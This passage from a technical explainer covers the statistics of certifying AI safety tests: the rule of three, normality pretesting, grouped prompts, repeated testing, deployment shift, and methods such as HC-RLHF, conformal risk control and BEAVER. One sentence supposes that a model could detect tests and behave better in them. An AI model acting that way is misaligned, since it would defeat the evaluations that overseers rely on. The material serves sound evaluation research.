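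### How rare an event a sample can rule out

If an event has probability p on each run, the probability that it never occurs in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Kaur (2026) calculated this probability in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* for several sample sizes, including those of three public test suites (250, 520 and 2,100 prompts).

| True rate of the event | 250 runs | 520 runs | 2,100 runs | 10,000 runs |
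|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

At confidence 1 − δ, n runs without the event rule out only rates above the p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = δ. That p is 1 − δ^(1/n), or roughly ln(1/δ)/n. At 95% confidence, the limit is about 3/n, since ln 20 is 2.996. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this *rule of three* for surgical complications in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). For 520 prompts without a harmful output, Kaur puts the limit at 0.57%. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and at 99.9% it becomes 6.9.

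A tester who tracks many kinds of failure will probably miss some. If each of 20 kinds occurs once in n runs on average, each has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of n runs, so the tester should expect to miss about seven. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) addresses this problem, which also arises when engineers monitor many components, most of which have never failed.

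The same limit applies to the tail of a continuous score. In example A, none of the 100 scores is near 1, but up to 3% of all outputs could still score that high. If 2.9% of outputs scored 1 and the rest averaged 0.30, the true mean would be 0.320, which is above the t bound of 0.317.

### Normality tests

People also often defend the t-test by saying that the histogram looked normal or that the scores passed a normality test such as Shapiro–Wilk. According to *Statistical Conclusion Validity*, most introductory textbooks recommend such formal tests, although many studies have found that they distort the error rates of the main test.

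Frumento (2023), in *Against normality testing*, explains why the p-value of a normality test is a poor guide to whether a t-test is reliable. Non-normality harms a t-test more when the scores are further from normal and less when n is larger, but the p-value falls in both cases. The normality test is therefore most likely to reject normality in large samples, where the departure matters least. Frumento ran the Shapiro–Wilk test on 292 numerical variables from the data sets supplied with the statistics program R. It rejected normality for 24% of variables with at most 30 observations, 72% of those with more than 50, and all 14 with more than 250.

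Frumento still considers the t-test safe for non-normal data, because its false-alarm rate stayed close to or below 5% in simulations with skewed distributions. But those simulations compared two groups of equal size from the same distribution, so the difference between the means was symmetric and the skewness canceled out. An upper bound for a single system has no second group to cancel the skewness.

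In small samples, the main danger is that the sample contains no scores from the tail. In the earlier example, the system's scores cluster around 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.02, except for the 1% that equal 1. A sample of 100 that contains a 1 will fail a normality test. The 37% of samples without a 1 consist entirely of normally distributed scores, so a test at the 5% level passes 95% of them. The t bound is below the true mean in about 97% of the samples that pass, compared with 35% of all samples, because the test rejects the samples in which the bound would have been right.

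Rochon, Gondan and Kieser (2012) measured this kind of selection effect in *To test or not to test*. They drew both groups in each pair from the same exponential distribution, so any significant difference between them was a false alarm. They kept drawing until they had 10,000 pairs in which both groups passed the Shapiro–Wilk test, then ran a two-sided t-test at the 5% level on each of those pairs.

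| Level of the normality test | False alarms, 30 scores per group | False alarms, 50 scores per group |
|---|---|---|
| No normality test | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 0.5% | 10.8% | 14.4% |
| 5% | 15.3% | 18.8% |
| 10% | 17.0% | 21.0% |

The more demanding the normality test, the less typical were the exponential samples that passed it, and the more often the t-test went wrong.

The whole procedure, which switched to a rank test (the Mann–Whitney U test) if either group failed the normality test, did much better. Its overall false-alarm rate for exponential data was between 4.8% and 5.6%, partly because large exponential samples rarely pass as normal. Rochon and colleagues concluded that pretesting is formally incorrect but did little harm in the cases they studied.

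A normality check is less reassuring in a safety test. When the skewness comes from rare failures, many samples contain no failures and pass the check. The usual fallback, a rank test, is also unsuitable because it does not bound the mean when scores are skewed. *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test* (2026) found that with 50 observations, the Wilcoxon test's false-alarm rate rises sharply with asymmetry, while the t-test's reaches about 10% only in extreme cases. A tester who knows the range of possible scores could use Gaffke's bound as the fallback instead. But for the system with clustered scores, using the t bound when a sample passes the check and Gaffke's when it doesn't reduces the miss rate only from about 35% to about 34%. Using Gaffke's bound from the start avoids the problem.

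Shamsudheen and Hennig (2019), in *Should we test the model assumptions before running a model-based test?*, partly defend pretesting. If some data sets are normal and others are not, checking for normality before choosing a test can detect real effects more often than always using either test. Their proof requires the result of the check to be independent, or nearly independent, of the result of the main test. Normal scores meet this requirement because the Shapiro–Wilk statistic depends only on the shape of the sample, which is independent of X̄ and s, but skewed scores do not, because a skewed sample that looks normal also tends to have a low mean.

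Checking normality on separate data removes this selection effect. With the clustered scores, a t bound computed from a fresh sample after the normality check passes would miss 35% of the time instead of 97%, but 35% is still seven times the nominal rate.

### The bootstrap

Bootstrap intervals do not assume normality, but the simplest version also fails in example B. It resamples the scores as the bootstrap t does, but reports the 1 − δ quantile of the resampled means as the upper bound. It fails because no resample can contain a value that the original sample lacks. Drawing more resamples reduces only the simulation error. Bowyer and colleagues used 10,000 resamples per interval, and coverage in small samples was still well below the nominal level.

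Gaffke's bound avoids this problem by adding a score at the top of the range, which is possible only because the tester knows the range.

### Groups of related prompts

Hoeffding's inequality and the t-test share several assumptions unrelated to the shape of the distribution. In their usual form, both assume that the scores are independent. Testers often break this assumption by writing many prompts from one template or sampling several answers to each prompt.

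Suppose n scores come in groups of m, and any two scores in the same group have correlation ρ. Each score then shares some of its variation with m − 1 others, and the variance of the sample mean is

(σ²/n) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The second factor is the *design effect*, which the survey statistician Leslie Kish introduced in 1965. Dividing n by it gives the *effective sample size*. The correct margin for a t bound is wider by a factor of the square root of the design effect, as *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains for two-sided intervals.

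The table shows what happens to a nominal 5% t bound that ignores the grouping, assuming many groups and a nearly normal sample mean. Kaur uses the first two combinations as illustrations. The third comes from *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study in which language models answered each of 120 prompts 20 times. Its 2,400 answers gave only as much information as 407 independent answers would.

| Group size m | Correlation ρ | Design effect | Effective size of 1,000 scores | Actual miss rate |
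|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 1.9 | 526 | 12% |
| 25 | 0.10 | 3.4 | 294 | 19% |
| 20 | 0.258 | 5.9 | 169 | 25% |

The correlation can be much higher when a model rates the same item repeatedly. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports correlations between 0.50 and 0.93 on one benchmark, so ten ratings of an item gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

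Grouping also weakens the rule of three. If 520 prompts come from 52 templates, and all ten prompts from a template pass or fail together, the tester has effectively run only 52 independent tests. If no prompt fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is then 5.6% instead of 0.57%.

The scores alone may not reveal the grouping. Shamsudheen and Hennig note that a test can detect dependence only if the dependence follows a known pattern, such as the order of the observations. The tester has to know which prompts belong together, and published results do not always give enough detail. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. A reader can calculate a 95% interval of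 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that produced a harmful response, but not the share of responses that were harmful, which is what matters to users.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends *clustered standard errors*, which estimate the dependence within groups from the data. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals based on these errors still covered the true value too rarely in small samples. Only a Bayesian method had the right coverage, with the advantage of using the same model that generated the data.

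A safer remedy is to draw whole groups of equal size at random, average the scores within each group and treat each average as one score. The averages are independent and stay within the original range, so Hoeffding's and Gaffke's bounds keep their guarantees. With 100 groups of ten, Hoeffding's margin widens from 0.039 to 0.122 because it is based on 100 averages instead of 1,000 scores. Gaffke's bound loosens less if the averages vary little.

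Grouping is not a problem if the tester draws each prompt separately at random from a fixed pool, even if that pool was built from only ten templates. However, the certificate then covers only that pool.

### Early stopping and repeated tests

Both formulas also assume that the tester chose n in advance. Suppose a tester computes a nominal 5% t bound halfway through and again at the end, intending to stop as soon as the bound is low enough. For normal scores, the chance that at least one of the two bounds is below the true mean is about 8%. If the tester kept adding scores and checking forever, both the t bound and Hoeffding's would be certain to fall below the true mean at some point, though Hoeffding's would usually take much longer.

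Starting again after a failure has a similar effect. A system with a failure rate just above 0.5% has a 5% chance of passing 598 tests in a row. If the developer can start over with fresh prompts after each failure, the chance of passing at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%.

The same problem arises when a developer tests k candidate systems on the same data and releases any that pass. Each unsafe candidate passes with probability at most δ, so the chance that at least one unsafe candidate passes is at most kδ. This chance equals kδ if every candidate is unsafe, each passes with probability exactly δ, and no two pass on the same data. Ten such candidates at δ = 0.05 would give a 50% chance of a wrong approval.

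The standard remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which tests each of k candidates at δ/k. The error probabilities then add up to at most δ, no matter how the results are related. The correction increases the margin in Hoeffding's bound modestly, by 33% for ten candidates and 82% for a thousand. It also works for k planned looks at accumulating data, though with some betting bounds a tester can stop at any time without it. A tester who computes several kinds of bound and reports the lowest needs the same correction.

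The Bonferroni correction is less reliable with the t-test because skewness distorts small error rates more than large ones. With a skewness of 5 and 100 scores, the Edgeworth formula gives a miss rate of about 2.2% for a nominal 0.5% bound. Ten candidates tested at that level could have a combined error rate of 22% instead of 5%.

The correction also requires that the developer not use the test scores to design later candidates. If the developer learns only that each candidate failed and stops at the first pass, the safety data cannot influence the next candidate, and dividing δ by the maximum number of attempts is enough. But a developer who sees the individual scores can design the next candidate to fix the failures on those particular prompts. Different scores could then have led to different systems, far more than were actually tested, so the final candidate needs fresh data.

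### From the test to deployment

A certificate applies to deployment only if the prompts there follow the test distribution, and Kaur shows how completely it can fail otherwise. Suppose a system responds harmfully to only one kind of prompt, which is almost absent from the test but makes up nearly all deployment traffic. The test will probably contain no harmful responses, yet almost every response in deployment will be harmful.

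Kaur compared two safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. This shows that the benchmarks do not represent ordinary use. They may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

A tester who can put a limit on how much deployment differs from the test can adjust the bound. For scores in [0, 1], if at most 2% of deployment prompts are of a new kind and the rest follow the test distribution, adding 0.02 to the bound is enough. If no kind of prompt is more than five times as common in deployment as in the test, the true mean is at most five times as high, so a bound of 0.57% becomes 2.9%. The 2% and the factor of five have to come from knowledge of the users. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from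 a test set to the far larger number of queries in deployment. It does not study changes in the kind of query, but it suggests building the test set from past usage or running a small beta test.

Even if the test prompts match the deployment prompts, the certificate could be wrong about deployment if the model can detect tests and behaves better in them. The test scores could still satisfy every other assumption.

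## Which assumption do published safety tests rely on?

The assumption behind a published safety test usually depends on where its scores come from. Learned costs have no natural maximum, and researchers who use them tend to use the t-test and assume normality. Verdicts and error rates always lie between 0 and 1, so researchers who use those can choose a bound that needs only a known range. Some recent methods avoid both assumptions by summing the probabilities that a language model assigns to its possible outputs.

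### A t-test on learned costs

Chittepu and colleagues' method, HC-RLHF, applies the t-test to language models. It extends Safe RLHF, which trains a model to be helpful while keeping its average cost, as rated by a separate cost model, below a threshold. Safe RLHF never verifies that the trained model meets the threshold. HC-RLHF adds this check by computing the t bound on held-out prompts.

The cost model has no known range, because its training uses only the differences between costs. It follows the Bradley–Terry model, under which a response with cost C₁ is the more harmful of the two with probability

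1 / (1 + e^(−(C₁ − C₂))).

A cost gap of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, and a gap of 12 means odds of about 163,000 to 1.

The formula also doesn't set the zero point, since adding 5 to every cost changes none of the differences. Yet the main experiments use a threshold of 0, and Chittepu and colleagues count a response with a positive cost as harmful. Safe RLHF sets the zero point with extra training terms that push the costs of harmful responses up and those of harmless responses down, but HC-RLHF omits these terms. A certificate that the average cost is below 0 therefore needs separate evidence of what a cost of 0 means, for example from people who label individual responses as harmful or harmless.

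The safety theorem assumes that costs are normally distributed. An appendix gives Hoeffding's bound for bounded costs, but the experiments use the t bound with δ = 0.1.

With the 4,000 safety prompts in the larger experiments, moderate skewness would change the miss rate only slightly. For costs with a skewness of 5, the Edgeworth formula gives 11.0% instead of 10%. The approximation would be much worse if a few responses in 10,000 had enormous costs, because many samples of 4,000 would contain one or none of those responses.

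### Would Hoeffding's bound have been affordable?

HC-RLHF builds in a large safety margin during training, which makes the choice of bound less important than it looks. The training objective requires

average cost + K × standard deviation ≤ τ.

The multiplier K is the sum of 4 times the t margin for the training batch and 2 times the t margin for the safety set. Chittepu and colleagues chose these factors because they balanced safety and helpfulness well in practice. If the batch is the 128 responses that their four processors generate at each step, K is about 0.50. The safety test requires the average cost to be only 0.020 standard deviations below the threshold.

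A model that met the training constraint would therefore pass the t-test with about 24 times the margin it needed. It would usually pass with Hoeffding's bound too. For 4,000 scores at δ = 0.1, Hoeffding's margin is 1.7% of the range, which is less than half a standard deviation unless the range exceeds 29 standard deviations. Hoeffding's inequality is hard to use here mainly because the range is missing, rather than because the bound is too wide.

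A developer could supply a range by capping the costs in code, and the certificate would then cover the capped cost. Suppose the costs average −10 with a standard deviation of 5, and the developer caps them at −20 and 20. At δ = 0.1, the margins for 4,000 scores would be 0.10 for the t-test, 0.11 for Gaffke's bound and 0.68 for Hoeffding's. Gaffke's bound has guaranteed coverage for the capped cost, and using it instead of the t-test would raise the certified average by less than 0.01.

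### What the HC-RLHF trials tested

To check the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues ran HC-RLHF 30 times on the smallest of their three models, Qwen2-1.5B, with a threshold of 0. Each run used 1,000 training examples resampled from the original data. They measured the average cost of each returned model on a large held-out data set. All 30 candidates passed the safety test, and none was unsafe on the held-out data.

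A procedure that returned unsafe models 10% of the time would have about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of producing no failures in 30 independent trials. With no failures in 30 trials, the exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 9.5%, just below the permitted 10%. The result is therefore mild evidence that the whole procedure meets its target in this setting.

The trials provide almost no evidence about the t bound, because a safety test can make a dangerous error only when it receives an unsafe candidate, and this one received none. If the t bound had missed the true mean 30% of the time, the results would probably have looked the same. Even a test that approved every candidate would have had a perfect record. The trials do support the training method, which reliably produced models with average costs below 0.

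To check the bound directly, a researcher could score one model on a large pool of prompts, set the threshold slightly below the model's average cost, and draw thousands of safety sets from the pool. The share of sets that led to approval would estimate the miss rate for a model just above the threshold, which is the case that matters most. This needs no retraining, so it would take little compute. If the true miss rate were 10%, the standard error would be about 0.3 percentage points with 10,000 safety sets, compared with 5.5 with 30 trials.

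The second experiment used Llama-3.2-3B, 72,000 training examples and 4,000 safety prompts. Chittepu and colleagues ran one trial at each of five thresholds: 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF returned a safe model every time, while Safe RLHF's model was unsafe at −9 and −12. They acknowledge that one trial cannot establish whether Safe RLHF's failure rate is acceptable. It cannot establish this for HC-RLHF either, because a single success is consistent, at 95% confidence, with any failure rate up to 95%.

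The guarantee also covers only the learned cost, which may not match other judgments of harm. Chittepu and colleagues asked an OpenAI model to compare the harmlessness of the two methods' responses to 100 new prompts. HC-RLHF won 46 comparisons, lost 29 and tied 25. If the methods were equally harmless, a gap at least this large would occur about 6% of the time. The comparison therefore favors HC-RLHF, as the cost model does, but less decisively.

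### Why earlier methods offered both bounds

HC-RLHF took its two bounds from earlier work. Philip Thomas, Georgios Theocharous and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh introduced High-Confidence Policy Improvement (HCPI) in 2015. It replaces an existing decision rule, or *policy*, only if a test on held-out data shows that the new one is better. According to *CSPI-MT* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2024), one HCPI test uses a concentration inequality, which is valid at every sample size, and others use the t-test or the bootstrap, which are approximate.

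By 2019, Seldonian algorithms for fair decisions, such as whom to approve for a loan, could use either Hoeffding's inequality or the t-test for the same step. The user might require that applicants who would fail to repay have similar chances of approval in two groups. The algorithm bounds the approval rate for these applicants separately in each group, giving each bound a share of δ, and then calculates the largest difference the bounds allow. This limit on the difference holds if both bounds hold.

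The designers offered the t-test because it needs less data, which is also why Thomas and colleagues allowed quasi-Seldonian algorithms. The designers considered the test's normality assumption reasonable because of the central limit theorem, but stated that the assumption does not hold in general.

These methods were especially short of data because they used records from old policies to evaluate new ones. Suppose an old policy treated each person with probability ½, and a tester wants to know the average outcome if everyone were treated. The tester can multiply each treated person's outcome by 2 and everyone else's by 0. The resulting scores have the correct average, but they range from 0 to 2 if the outcomes range from 0 to 1. If the old policy treated only 1% of people, the scores would range from 0 to 100, and a tester using Hoeffding's inequality would need 10,000 times as much data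 as for scores between 0 and 1.

### What later tests of the two versions found

CSPI-MT is a successor to HCPI for policies that treat everyone whose score exceeds a cutoff. Cho and colleagues compared it with modified versions of HCPI, using 500 simulations at each permitted error rate from 1% to 20%. In the three settings where improvement was possible, at least half of the available cutoffs were better than the existing policy, but the version of HCPI with a Hoeffding-type bound never found an improvement.

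This is because the Hoeffding-type bound requires large margins. In one simulation, the best cutoff raised the average outcome by 0.5, but the bound used a sub-Gaussian constant of 66. At an error rate of 5%, the tester would need about 104,000 held-out observations to shrink the margin to 0.5. In another setting, based on a French trial of counseling for job seekers, the constant was 5.6 and the held-out sample was 20,000, so a new policy had to raise the estimated re-employment rate by 9.7 percentage points to pass.

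CSPI-MT and the t-test version of HCPI both rely on approximate normality. Both found improvements, but CSPI-MT found them more often because it reduces the variance by predicting outcomes from personal characteristics, and it can also test several cutoffs together. At an error rate of 5%, it found an improvement more than twice as often as the t-test version in two simulations and about 50% more often in the French data.

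To check for false approvals, Cho and colleagues simulated a treatment that makes the average outcome worse, starting from a policy of treating nobody, so any change is an error. Picking the cutoff with the best estimated result, without a safety test, caused an error more than 80% of the time. The t-test version and CSPI-MT stayed below the permitted error rate throughout. The paper gives the sample size as 2,000 in one place and 12,000 in another.

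This simulation is a better check than the HC-RLHF trials because the safety test received only bad candidates. It is still an easy case for the t-test because the simulated outcomes have normal noise and the weighted scores are almost symmetric about 0. It therefore doesn't show how the t-test performs on a treatment that does serious harm in rare cases.

In *SNPL*, Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025) also offered two versions of their method, which checks several outcomes at once, such as whether a policy for sending text messages keeps more users without raising costs too much. The finite-sample version assumes outcomes in [0, 1] and uses an empirical Bernstein bound, while the large-sample version uses a normal approximation. They included the large-sample version because they considered finite-sample bounds often too conservative in practice.

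The data came from a real experiment in which each person had a 50% chance of receiving each of two treatments. Comparing two weighted outcomes gives scores with a range of 4, so Hoeffding's inequality would need 16 times as much data as for scores with a range of 1. Cho and colleagues had about 13,000 observations to choose among 2,949 policies. Across 300 simulations at a permitted error rate of 10%, neither version of SNPL returned a policy that violated its constraints. This suggests that the corrections for testing many policies made even the normal version cautious, but it does not show that the normal approximation would be accurate without them.

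### Boundedness in control systems

Scoring each step of a control system, such as a robot's, as a yes or a no keeps the harm scores bounded. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) shows how to certify that a system in a safe set of states will probably still be there one step later, without knowing how the system works or how random disturbances affect it. The certificate states, with confidence at least 1 − δ, that at least a fraction 1 − α₁ of the safe states have a probability of at least 1 − α₂ of leading to another safe state.

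The certificate thus allows two kinds of exception besides the usual δ. Some states may be unreliable, and even a reliable state can occasionally lead to an unsafe one. To separate the two, a tester can pick a state, run the system from it many times, and repeat this for many states. Two of Wu and colleagues' three proposed methods do this, using Hoeffding's inequality along with other tools. The third runs the system once from each state and does not use Hoeffding's inequality.

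The guarantee weakens over many steps. If α₂ is 0.01 and every state the system visits is reliable, the probability of staying safe for 100 steps could still be as low as 37%. Wu and colleagues sample states evenly across the safe set, but a system could spend most of its time in the few unreliable ones. They note that their proofs work for other sampling distributions, so a tester could instead sample from the states the system visits in use.

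Their review of related certificates also found errors unrelated to boundedness. One method reuses the same error allowance at several stages, so its overall error rate could exceed the stated one. Several others apply Chebyshev's inequality to a function chosen with the same data, but the inequality covers only a function fixed in advance.

### Three bounds on 716 language-model settings

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) compares bounds that require only that errors lie in a known range, here 0 to 1. For a factual question, the error is 0 if the answer is correct and 1 if it is wrong. In *conformal risk control*, a system answers only when its confidence score is above a cutoff. The tester chooses the cutoff so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average error among the answers given is below a target.

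The method tries cutoffs from the strictest down and stops at the first one that fails, so it can use the full δ for each cutoff without a Bonferroni correction. To certify any cutoff whose true error is above the target, the method must certify the first such cutoff in the sequence. This can happen only if the bound is wrong at that cutoff, which has probability at most δ.

Kotte tested six open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on eight data sets, using up to six confidence scores. This gave 179 combinations, each with four strict targets between 5% and 20%, for 716 settings. The table shows how many of these settings each bound certified at δ = 0.1, along with results for two looser targets.

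| Settings | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 716, strict targets | 51 (7.1%) | 72 (10.1%) | 80 (11.2%) |
| 88 with error variance below 0.1 | 47 | 65 | 72 |
| 628 with higher error variance | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| 179 with a 30% target | 42 | 35 | 41 |
| 179 with a 40% target | 57 | 48 | 55 |

At the strict targets, empirical Bernstein certified every setting that Hoeffding's bound did, and betting certified every setting that empirical Bernstein did. Betting's advantage was largest when data were scarce. With only 10% of the data available for choosing the cutoff, Hoeffding's bound certified 1.1% of settings, empirical Bernstein 1.9% and betting 4.2%.

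Hoeffding's bound did best at the looser targets. The answers there contain more errors and so have a higher variance, which makes the empirical Bernstein bound wider than Hoeffding's. Kotte calculated when Hoeffding's bound can beat the empirical Bernstein bound for right-or-wrong answers. With 88 answers, this can happen at any target above 16.9%, and no other number of answers gives a lower threshold.

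Kotte's comparison makes Hoeffding's bound look slightly weaker than it is. The formula uses ln(2/δ), although a one-sided bound needs only ln(1/δ), which makes the margin 14% too wide at δ = 0.1. For a target of 10%, Kotte's version needs 150 answers even if all of them are correct, while the one-sided version needs 116. The empirical Bernstein bound needs 71. The betting method needs at least 49 because it limits the size of each bet, and the exact binomial bound needs only 22. Kotte's main comparison leaves out the exact bound, which would have been the natural benchmark for right-or-wrong answers.

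Such minimums can make it impossible to certify even a perfect model. At a target of 5%, Kotte's version of Hoeffding's bound needs 600 correct answers, but in one data set, on extracting structured data, only 360 of the 600 examples are available for choosing the cutoff.

Most of the uncertified settings failed because the model's average error was too far above the target, which no bound can fix. If the average error is μ and the target is α, the system must decline to answer at least a fraction (μ − α)/(1 − α) of the questions. On one question-answering data set, the average error was 80%, so meeting a 10% target would require declining at least 78% of the questions, and more if the confidence scores did not perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones.

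None of the certified settings exceeded its target on the test data. When Kotte repeated the experiment with five random splits, Hoeffding's bound had 1 violation among 261 certificates, empirical Bernstein had 1 among 361 and betting had 1 among 409. These rates are far below the permitted 10%, though the settings share models and data and so are not independent. A tighter bound that combines Hoeffding's and Bentkus's inequalities had 6 violations among 479 certificates, or 1.3%, which is higher but still well below 10%.

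Kotte chose cutoffs on one data set and used them on another in 16 cases, and the certificates failed in 14 of them because the average error exceeded the target. The errors still lay between 0 and 1, but the new questions did not come from the same distribution as the old ones, which the certificates require.

### Bounding the probability of harmful output

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* applies the exact Clopper–Pearson interval to pass-or-fail verdicts to bound the probability of a harmful output. The bound applies only to repeated outputs for one fixed prompt.

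The same paper adds a lower bound on the probability of harm that involves no sampling error. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the exact probability of that response. An algorithm can search for harmful responses and add up their probabilities. The total cannot exceed the true probability of harm, even if the search misses most harmful responses. Using the model's internal activations to guide the search finds harmful responses faster, and the bound remains valid if that guidance has errors, although it becomes weaker.

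In one experiment, sampling 1,000 tokens from a small Llama model produced no harmful response, which gave a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval of 0 to 5.2%. With the same number of tokens, the search found harmful responses with a total probability of at least 0.00000043. This proved that harmful output was possible, which sampling had not, but it did not lower the upper limit. Such a lower bound can show that a model fails a safety requirement, but not that it passes.

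*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes lower and upper limits on the probability of harm. Its algorithm repeatedly extends the most probable unfinished response and checks each finished one. The total probability of the harmful responses found so far is the lower limit. Adding the probability of everything still unresolved gives the upper limit. Neither limit has a δ, because nothing in the calculation is random.

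They applied the method to five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using 300 prompts for each task. They called a prompt risky if the probability of a violation was above 10%, and safe otherwise. For the smallest model on a test of insecure code, the algorithm proved that 103 prompts were risky and 54 were safe, and left 143 undecided. The responses were at most 32 tokens long, and the number of possible responses grows so quickly with length that the method cannot yet handle much longer ones. It also needs the model's token probabilities, which outside testers often cannot get.

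Wadhwa and colleagues report that BEAVER identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method given the same amount of computation. However, that sampling method adds up the probabilities of the distinct responses it draws, which is slower than applying a binomial test to the number of violations. If the true violation rate were 10% or less, 4 or more violations in 10 responses would occur at most 1.3% of the time. On the toxicity task, one model's violation rate averaged at least 68%, and a prompt with that rate would give 4 or more violations in 10 responses about 98% of the time. Ten responses take at most 320 runs of the model, while BEAVER averaged 595. BEAVER's advantage in such cases is that it gives certainty for each prompt.

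To cover more than single prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues drew the 300 prompts at random from a larger pool of requests combined with adversarial instructions, then computed a Clopper–Pearson interval for the share of the pool that BEAVER would identify as risky. At 95% confidence, at least 42% of the pool was risky for every model on the task of leaking private email addresses, and at least 27% on insecure code. These lower bounds certify risk. To certify safety, they would have to count every undecided prompt as risky, and for the smallest model on insecure code that would mean 246 of the 300.
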